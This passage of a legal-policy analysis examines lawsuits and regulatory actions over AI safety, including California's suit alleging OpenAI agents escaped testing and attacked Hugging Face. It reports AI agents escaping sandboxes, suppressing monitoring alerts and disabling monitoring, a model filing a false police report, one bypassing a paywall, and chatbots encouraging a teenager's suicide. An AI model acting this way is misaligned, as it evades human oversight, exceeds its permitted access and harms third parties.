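California has one of the strongest modern precedents for this kind of suit. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a state appeals court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it endangered children. The trial judge had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to inspect homes and remove the hazard. The appeals court limited the order to homes built before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Trial judges in San Francisco must follow the decision unless a higher court or another appeals court disagrees with it.

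The case helps Bonta in two ways. The court treated the danger to many separate households as an injury to a public right, which weakens the argument that each hacked server is a private matter. It also approved an order meant to prevent future poisoning rather than compensate for past harm. But it required proof that the companies knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint. Bonta's allegations about missed warning signs and nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings on AI cyberattacks are probably meant to meet a similar standard.

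Courts elsewhere have rejected such claims. The Rhode Island Supreme Court threw out a verdict against lead paint makers in 2008, partly because they no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. It also objected that manufacturers do not control their products after the sale, that they could face liability forever, and that legislators, not judges, should make the policies that govern them.

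Most of these objections do not apply to California's case. OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own research environment, not being misused by a customer, and OpenAI could have shut them down. In that respect, the case is closer to old disputes over explosives stored near houses than to the opioid suits. Causation may also be easier to prove, because OpenAI admits that its agents attacked Hugging Face. In 2021, a California trial judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid makers because the local governments had not shown that misleading marketing, rather than proper medical care, had caused the harmful prescriptions.

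Oklahoma's concern about judges making policy applies here, as it does to the October suits. The lead paint case also suggests that such litigation can be slow. Santa Clara County filed the original suit in 2000, and the settlement came 19 years later, compared with almost three years for the states' litigation against Meta.

### How the Unfair Competition Law claim works

Bonta's other claim relies on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The UCL does not require the practice to be a sale, so it can cover an internal test more naturally than a statute limited to consumer transactions. The complaint's opening contains allegations that fit each kind of violation, and any one kind would be enough.

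The fraud theory is a familiar deception claim and requires the least new law of any part of the case. Bonta says OpenAI promised secure sandboxes and robust monitoring, then broke its own policies. One was the Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks, which called for continuous monitoring that the state says OpenAI never put in place (Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026)).

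The "unlawful" part of the UCL lets the state sue over violations of other laws. Public nuisance is unlawful, so the nuisance claim could support this one, but if it failed, this one would fail too. California's computer crime statute punishes people who knowingly gain access without permission, but OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, fits poorly because it treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, although a separate category covers some models that deceive their developer to evade its controls. SB 53 also bans certain false statements about catastrophic risk, which might help the state, but the cover of Bonta's complaint lists only the UCL and the nuisance statute.

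A practice can be unfair without breaking any other law, but California's appeals courts disagree about what "unfair" means. Some judges weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, which would repeat the argument over nuisance. Others use the federal test, which would protect the owners of hacked websites only if they counted as consumers. A third group requires the practice to go against a public policy found in a specific constitutional, statutory or regulatory provision. OpenAI would presumably prefer this third definition, because legislators have written few rules on how to test a model safely.

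### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

The state seeks an injunction, abatement of the nuisance and disgorgement (surrender of profits from the illegal conduct). It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the combined maximum would be $400,000. If each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face counted as one, it would be $88 million.

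The deception claim could cost OpenAI far more. In a 2022 case over surgical mesh, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on a count of its misleading communications. If the judge in this case counted OpenAI's assurances by the number of Californians who saw them, the company could face much larger penalties for those statements than for the escapes, even though the suit is about dangerous testing.

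OpenAI has objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from its instructions or goals. The objection about being singled out is weak as a legal defense, because a defendant can't excuse a nuisance by showing that others create the same one. The improvements matter more, because an injunction has to prevent future harm. In reply, Bonta can cite OpenAI's October report that its internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He can also cite its researchers' finding a month later that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

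In a November 22 newsletter, Bonta wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" and put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court ruling had been reported by early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint. OpenAI will probably file a demurrer, a motion arguing that the state would have no valid claim even if every allegation were true. The ruling on that motion should give the first indication of whether nuisance law covers AI testing.

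### Could a judge supervise model testing?

An order to "test safely" would be too vague to enforce, so a workable injunction would need to name particular tests and precautions. Bonta's public demand is also general. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its business practices, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

The court could, for example, forbid OpenAI from running a model with its cyber safeguards removed unless an independent engineer had confirmed that the sandbox was isolated. It could also require the company to keep logs that agents can't alter, to have people on duty who can stop a test, and to notify victims and the state within a fixed time after an escape. A judge could impose these terms without deciding whether a model was aligned with human values. Some of the wording would come from OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework,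 so the company would struggle to argue that those terms were unworkable.

The monitoring term would be the most difficult. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions that tell a model to behave. Staff can't read everything a thousand agents write, so some of the monitoring has to be automated. But if agents can switch off alerts, a court needs evidence that the monitor still works when a model is trying to defeat it. Someone would have to test this again for each new model.

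A simpler order would forbid OpenAI's agents to enter anyone else's computers without permission. Breaches would be easy to recognize, and the judge would not need to choose a method of preventing them. But a California court can generally punish contempt only if the defendant was able to obey and willfully disobeyed. OpenAI could argue that it had taken every known precaution and the agents escaped anyway. If the judge accepted that excuse, the order would do little. If the judge rejected it, OpenAI's only sure way to comply would be to stop testing its most capable models.

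In technical cases, judges can appoint a neutral expert or an independent monitor, and they can modify an injunction when circumstances change. A monitor with access to OpenAI's test records could react much faster than the court. Appeals can also cause delay, because in California they usually suspend an order to do something, while an order not to do something stays in force. If the judge ordered OpenAI to build a monitoring system, the company could probably delay it for years by appealing. A ban on specified tests until such a system exists would be more likely to take effect at once.

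The state says OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1. A six-day pause is very different from an open-ended ban, but it would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that any interruption would be ruinous. The two sides may well settle on terms like these and ask the court to enter them as a consent judgment. OpenAI's engineers could then help write the rules, though the public would depend on Bonta's office to notice if the rules were too weak.

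### The suit to halt five companies

Four days before Bonta sued, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Their request is much more drastic than Bonta's. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

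Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on the companies' own words. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at roughly 25 percent, and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also lists alleged incidents beyond OpenAI's, such as an Anthropic model sending a false report to the Philadelphia police and another agent getting around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The plaintiffs conclude that the companies can't reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm.

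Public Citizen and its partners must first show that they are entitled to sue. An attorney general can enforce the UCL without having lost anything, but since 2004 a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the illegal practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test if it diverted staff time or other resources to counter a practice that threatened its mission. Resources spent on the lawsuit itself do not count. The groups could point to work they did in response to AI attacks, but the companies will probably argue that campaigning against AI was already part of the groups' ordinary work. The groups must also connect their costs to each of the five companies.

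The nonprofits did not bring a public nuisance claim, probably because a private plaintiff must have a special injury, different from the public's. A private plaintiff did bring one against OpenAI in an earlier federal suit, along with claims of defective design and failure to warn, as the plaintiff explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The UCL gives private plaintiffs no damages or civil penalties, so the nonprofits are seeking only an injunction. Unlike Bonta, they could not issue subpoenas before filing, so they had to rely on public statements and news reports.

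Their suit avoids one weakness of California's, because an order against five leading developers would not simply give the lead to OpenAI's rivals in the United States, though it would still not cover other American companies or developers abroad. A ban on training larger models might also be easier to write and enforce than detailed rules for sandboxes. But it would stop useful work along with dangerous work, and the judge would have to find that no narrower order could protect the public. The evidence of escapes supports better containment much more directly than it supports an end to development. Bonta's suit therefore has the better chance of producing a binding duty.

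## Conditions set by charity regulators and federal agencies

Rob Bonta obtained a list of safety commitments from OpenAI without a lawsuit, a year before he sued the company over its escaped agents. OpenAI wanted to restructure, and because a charity controlled it, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could have asked a court to block the deal. Federal agencies also bargain with AI developers, but no federal statute makes an agency responsible for the safety of AI models, so each has to use a power that Congress created for another purpose.

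### What OpenAI promised in order to restructure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. A charity has no owners to sue its directors if they misuse its assets, so the law gives that job to the attorney general. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even if the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

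OpenAI first proposed to free its business entirely from its nonprofit's oversight. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank. Under pressure from her and California Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It controls the company through a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove directors.

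The California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum on October 27, 2025, listing the company's promises. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained nearly the same promises as a condition of her Statement of No Objection.

The most important safety terms concern the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation, not the company. The committee oversees safety practices in model development and deployment, and can require precautions, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A separate contract between the foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. Bonta is entitled to a copy of that contract, but the public is not. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see everything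 its directors see.

On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation would normally balance the two. The duty is weaker than it sounds, because the mission is to make AGI benefit humanity, not to avoid accidents. A director could approve a risky test and still comply if they sincerely believed that the world would be better off if OpenAI reached AGI before its rivals.

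The memorandum's notice terms mostly protect the foundation's control. OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in the foundation's power to appoint directors. It must also warn him of any material change to the committee's authority. Senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter and provide timely information about operations before each meeting. But no term requires OpenAI to report a safety incident when one happens.

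If OpenAI broke a promise, Bonta could take the dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, where his nuisance case is now pending. The memorandum sets no penalties, so he would have to persuade a judge to order OpenAI to keep the promise. He agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had told him everything material, and he reserved all his other rights. If the company had misled him, he could presumably challenge the restructuring again, but a judge would be reluctant to undo a deal on which investors had since staked billions of dollars.

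Critics thought the attorneys general settled for too little. A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits wanted them to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity, following the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that converted in the 1990s (San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*). Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Bargaining can also mix safety with other goals. The memorandum's first term keeps OpenAI's headquarters in California, and Bonta listed that concession alongside safety in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

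Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates, still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. But its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, mainly because of the directors' duty on safety.

### The commitments since the Hugging Face attack

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. This is good evidence that the committee can affect releases. The foundation's board had already set out the committee's authority in September 2024, and the attorneys general made that authority harder to remove, so the testimony is weaker evidence for the value of the memorandum.

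The July attack tested whether that power extends to internal deployment. A term-by-term review by Not For Private Gain (2026) rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors reading its models' written reasoning did not run on those evaluations.

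These facts suggest carelessness, but they don't show that the directors put profit ahead of the mission. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the directors or the committee heard about the warning signs. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. When a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, about safety research staff at the foundation, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety". OpenAI also promised that, within a year of the restructuring, it would name a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. It had not done so as of September.

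Delaware has come closest to using its leverage. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Justice served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The subpoena gives Jennings a way to find out what the directors knew, but it does not accuse them of a breach. Bonta's suit relies on nuisance and unfair competition law, not charity law. That choice makes sense because those laws apply to the testing itself, while a claim under the memorandum's main safety duty would require him to prove what the directors considered when they made a decision, or that they made one at all.

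### Why charity law fits so few companies

The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI only because a charity controlled it. Google, Meta and SpaceX are ordinary companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but no charity owns it, and Delaware leaves it to shareholders to enforce such a company's public purpose. To sue, they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, as little as $2 million worth. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so many investors could meet that threshold, but few are likely to sue the company for putting profit ahead of safety.

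OpenAI made its concessions when it needed the attorneys general not to object, and it no longer needs that. They may soon have another chance to seek concessions, since OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier. If the offering would reduce the foundation's control, OpenAI would have to notify Bonta first, and he could ask for something in return, such as a duty to report escapes.

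### What the Federal Trade Commission can order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act even when a company does not need its approval. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive practices in almost every industry, under tests that many states have copied.

The FTC's main weakness is that it generally can't fine a company for a first violation unless the company broke a more specific rule or statute. It usually negotiates a consent order instead, which can impose duties for 20 years. If the company breaks the order, the agency can seek more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook, for example, accepted an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for allegedly breaking it.

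The FTC used to get around this weakness by asking federal judges to make companies give up their illegal gains. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a payday lender challenged an order to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision the FTC had relied on authorizes a "permanent injunction" but not money awards. The FTC can still seek refunds for customers, but it usually has to win an administrative case and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. In Shavell's model, a developer that expects only an order after its first violation has little financial reason to prevent that violation.

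The order itself can still be severe. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the FTC alleged that its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC based that case on unfairness, so it could act against a harmful AI system without showing that the company had broken a promise. But a vague order is as hard for the FTC to defend as for a state. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a reasonable data-security program, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do.

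### From chatbot inquiry to executive testimony

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. SiliconANGLE's *FTC questions OpenAI, Meta and others over child protections in AI companions* (2025) lists them as Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand reports from companies without suspecting them of wrongdoing. The inquiry did not require the companies to change their chatbots.

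Three months later, in December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service. The FTC had alleged in 2024 that one of the service's features could produce detailed fake reviews from very little input, and the resulting order barred Rytr from selling any service for generating reviews. The FTC now cited the White House's AI Action Plan and concluded that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation. After that decision, the commission would find it awkward to argue that a frontier model is unlawful just because criminals could use it to write malware.

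The FTC took a harder line on the developers' own conduct in 2026. On September 30, an official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR. The investigation predated the Hugging Face attack, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic each received a civil investigative demand, the FTC's version of a subpoena, more than 50 pages long. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). That combination suggests a deception case like those the states have brought.

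The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), Anthropic had disclosed that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The disclosure means that Anthropic's lawyers considered an order about model design realistic enough to mention, though it was not a prediction, since companies selling shares have strong reasons to list everything that might go wrong.

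METR's inclusion is odder because the FTC Act mostly exempts genuine nonprofits, so the agency may be unable to sue it. The FTC can still demand evidence from anyone who may have it, and METR's reports contain some of the best public evidence on the July attack. If evaluators come to expect their work to lead to a federal investigation, fewer of them may want to do it.

### How a product-safety regulator differs

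The highway safety regulator, NHTSA, has powers that the FTC lacks. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, a carmaker that learns of a safety defect must report it and fix it for free. If the company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall without having to show that anyone deceived the buyer.

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, after Teslas using it had hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla disagreed with the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled more than two million cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads, and sent them a software update with more alerts. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into whether the update worked, because updated cars had also crashed.

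The Autopilot recall took more than two years, so NHTSA was hardly faster than the states that sued Meta. But the agency treated foreseeable misuse by drivers as a flaw in the software's design, and it could check the remedy against crash reports that companies must file. A similar agency for AI could tell a developer to fix a chatbot that encourages self-harm, then check whether the new version still did. The FTC would first have to argue that the same problem was an unfair or deceptive practice.

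### What the Commerce Department can require

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's specialist in testing frontier models, has even less authority than the FTC. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and evaluates models for dangers such as hacking ability and help with biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to new models before and after release. But CAISI has no statutory power to make a developer submit a model, fix a problem or delay a launch.

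The same department does control exports, and in June 2026 it used that power on a frontier developer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Within days, the department blocked foreign access to both, which forced Anthropic to shut them down. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

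By June 27, the government had partly lifted the ban and was deciding which companies could use the models. OpenAI, which was not subject to the ban, agreed to let the administration screen users of its new model (Ruwitch and Simon, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, 2026). The department removed the remaining restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

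No lawsuit described so far has affected a frontier model this quickly. But export law was designed for a different purpose. It let officials stop access to the models, but it contains no standard for how well a chatbot's safeguards must work, so other developers could not know what would satisfy the department. Export controls also concern what reaches foreigners, which makes them poorly suited to entirely domestic dangers, such as agents escaping from a laboratory in San Francisco into a server in Virginia.

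The federal government might also be able to use the Defense Production Act to impose safety conditions. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Trump's administration does not appear to have used the act, or emergency powers, to impose a safety condition on a frontier model in 2026, though the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act in its contract dispute with Anthropic.

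### A White House mandate without a stated penalty

In October 2026, the White House tried to create a reporting duty by announcing one. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials Trump appointed to oversee AI policy, responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose such incidents and repair the harm, and said the process was "not optional". The statement named no penalty for a company that did not disclose an incident, as Curi, Caputo and Fried noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026).

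The task force held its first official meeting a week later and began a 120-day period, ending in February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Defense undersecretary Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, will build a system for laboratories to report breaches and hacks. Trump has called the earlier accord "morally binding".

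A developer would still be unwise to ignore the task force, because its leaders have powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC, which sent its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI five days after the statement. Michael helps run the Pentagon, a major AI customer. A company may therefore report an incident to avoid an investigation or keep a contract, even though no judge could punish it for staying silent. Officials can apply this kind of pressure quickly, but they can also apply it selectively. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny.

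### Agency powers after *Loper Bright*

Agencies now have a harder time defending a broad reading of an old statute when a developer challenges them in court. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they can still find an agency's expertise persuasive, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion.

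In August 2024, a federal judge in Texas cited *Loper Bright* in striking down the FTC's nationwide ban on noncompete agreements, and the agency dropped its appeal a year later. A general FTC rule requiring safety tests for frontier models would face a similar challenge. Individual cases against AI companies are less vulnerable, because Congress deliberately wrote the ban on unfair and deceptive practices broadly and defined what makes a practice unfair. Even so, if the FTC argued that a model's escape from an internal test had injured consumers, the judge would not have to defer to the agency's reading of the law.

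Export controls are better protected from court challenges because *Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how courts review agencies, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from that kind of review. Anthropic could still have argued in June that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department's earlier guidance had generally treated the use of software on someone else's server as a service, not an export, and most people use Claude that way. But the restrictions lasted less than three weeks, and a court would probably have needed longer than that to decide. Even a successful lawsuit would also have cost a company about to sell shares to the public much more than cooperating.

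## Injury lawsuits against chatbot makers

An injured person can sue a chatbot maker without waiting for an agency or an attorney general to act. If the plaintiff wins, the court usually orders the company to pay damages, not to change its product, so any safety duty arises indirectly. To decide the case, the court has to say what the company should have done, and other chatbot makers learn that they may have to pay damages if they do less. Only an appeals court's ruling binds other judges. A trial judge's ruling may persuade them, and a jury's verdict sets no precedent, though it helps lawyers estimate what similar cases are worth.

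### Raine v. OpenAI, element by element

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on August 26, 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged his plans and helped him carry them out, according to their lawyers' announcement, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025). Four of the complaint's seven claims concern the product itself: design defect and failure to warn, each brought once under strict liability and once under negligence.

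A negligence claim requires a duty of care. California presumes that people owe reasonable care to anyone their conduct might foreseeably injure, and a company normally owes it to its own customers. OpenAI's most useful precedent may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The Raines can answer that they are suing because ChatGPT put Adam in greater danger, not because it failed to rescue him, and that the ordinary duty of care covers their claim.

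The Raines must next show that OpenAI breached that duty. They allege that the company squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into a week so that it could launch before a Google product. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nothing ended the conversations. If a jury accepts the second allegation, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it couldn't have known about the danger.

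Under strict liability, the Raines would have to prove a defect instead of a breach. California has two tests for a defective design, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The second weighs the design's risks against its benefits, including whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Under this second test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. That is a large advantage for a family that can't see how the company built its model.

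The Raines allege that OpenAI had a safer alternative because it could already block users who asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI could reasonably reply that refusing to reproduce a song lyric harms nobody, while cutting off a suicidal teenager mid-conversation might leave him more alone. A jury would probably need evidence from psychiatrists to choose between blocking these conversations and continuing them.

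Strict liability applies only if ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI argues that it is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Even if OpenAI wins that argument, the case could continue on negligence claims, as in the California suits over social media addiction. A state judge ruled in 2023 that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded about $6 million.

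Causation will probably be the hardest element to prove. The Raines must show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in Adam's death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act, so that an earlier wrong is not considered its legal cause. California recognizes exceptions, for instance when the defendant's negligence caused a mental condition that produced an uncontrollable impulse. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI said that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The family has better evidence than most plaintiffs in such cases, because the chat logs record what ChatGPT told him and when.

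Damage is easy to prove when someone has died. The wrongful death claim is for the parents' own loss, and the survival action lets Adam's estate recover for what he suffered. The estate can also win punitive damages, but only by proving malice, oppression or fraud with clear and convincing evidence. This requirement may explain why the Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege intentional misconduct, saying OpenAI had twice relaxed its models' rules on suicide before Adam died.

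The Raines' claim under the Unfair Competition Law could impose safety duties on OpenAI directly, because they ask for an injunction. It would require age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. These requirements are much more specific than most of the orders the attorneys general have requested, and a judge could check whether OpenAI had complied.

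### Where the case stands

No judge has yet decided in the Raines' case whether ChatGPT is a product, and no trial date had been reported by early December 2026. In February, a San Francisco judge combined the case with 11 others for joint handling and paused them all until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026)). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. One judge can now decide the shared legal questions for all 12 cases, which saves money and avoids conflicting rulings, but the Raines, who sued first, have to wait for the other plaintiffs.

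The group has since grown to 33 suits, which are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. One of the newest suits is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, eight months after the Raines sued. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that, in July, plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 suits in litigation that could last for years.

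Some cases will proceed separately in federal court. After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, his mother's estate sued in state court and his estate sued in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal suit, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). A federal judge could therefore rule on some of the same questions before Schulman does.

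### What the judge held in Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling so far came in a case against a smaller company, Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to one of the characters and died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of Garcia's claims go ahead.

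Conway held that Character.AI was a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of a proper age check, but not where they concerned the ideas and expressions in a conversation. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A chatbot's habit of agreeing with its user also comes from the company's training choices, but it appears only in the words of the conversation.

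The company also argued that the First Amendment protects what its characters say. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should qualify. She did let it assert its users' right to receive speech. She had only declined to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds before seeing the evidence, though news reports often said she had ruled that chatbots have no free speech rights.

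In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. The settlement sets no precedent and prevented an appeals court from reviewing Conway's reasoning. Other plaintiffs can still quote her order, but Schulman doesn't have to follow it.

### A stalking victim's emergency request

Damages come too late to protect someone who is still in danger. On April 9, 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court to order OpenAI to act against her former boyfriend, a ChatGPT user. She says GPT-4o reinforced his belief that he had cured sleep apnea. She says it also wrote clinical-looking reports portraying her as abusive, and that he sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)).

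Doe's complaint alleges that OpenAI's automated system shut down the user's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. An employee reviewed the account, which included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", and restored it. In November, Doe reported the user to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, took no action. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges including communicating bomb threats. In April, a court ordered his release because the state had been too slow to move him from jail to a mental health facility.

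In *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (Edelson PC, 2026), Doe's lawyers asked for a temporary restraining order requiring OpenAI to cut off the man's access, tell Doe if he tried to return, warn the police and anyone else he had threatened, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI agreed the same day, without a court order, to suspend his account "pending a full review" but promised nothing on the other requests. The court scheduled a hearing for April 13, but no decision on the application appears to have been reported.

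The negligence claim is stronger here than in most chatbot cases because OpenAI had two specific warnings about one man, including a report from his victim. The remedy is more difficult because Doe sued OpenAI, not her former boyfriend, so the judge would have had to restrict his access and release his private messages without hearing from him. Ordering OpenAI to keep the logs would not have raised this problem.

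### The Tumbler Ridge suits and a duty to warn police

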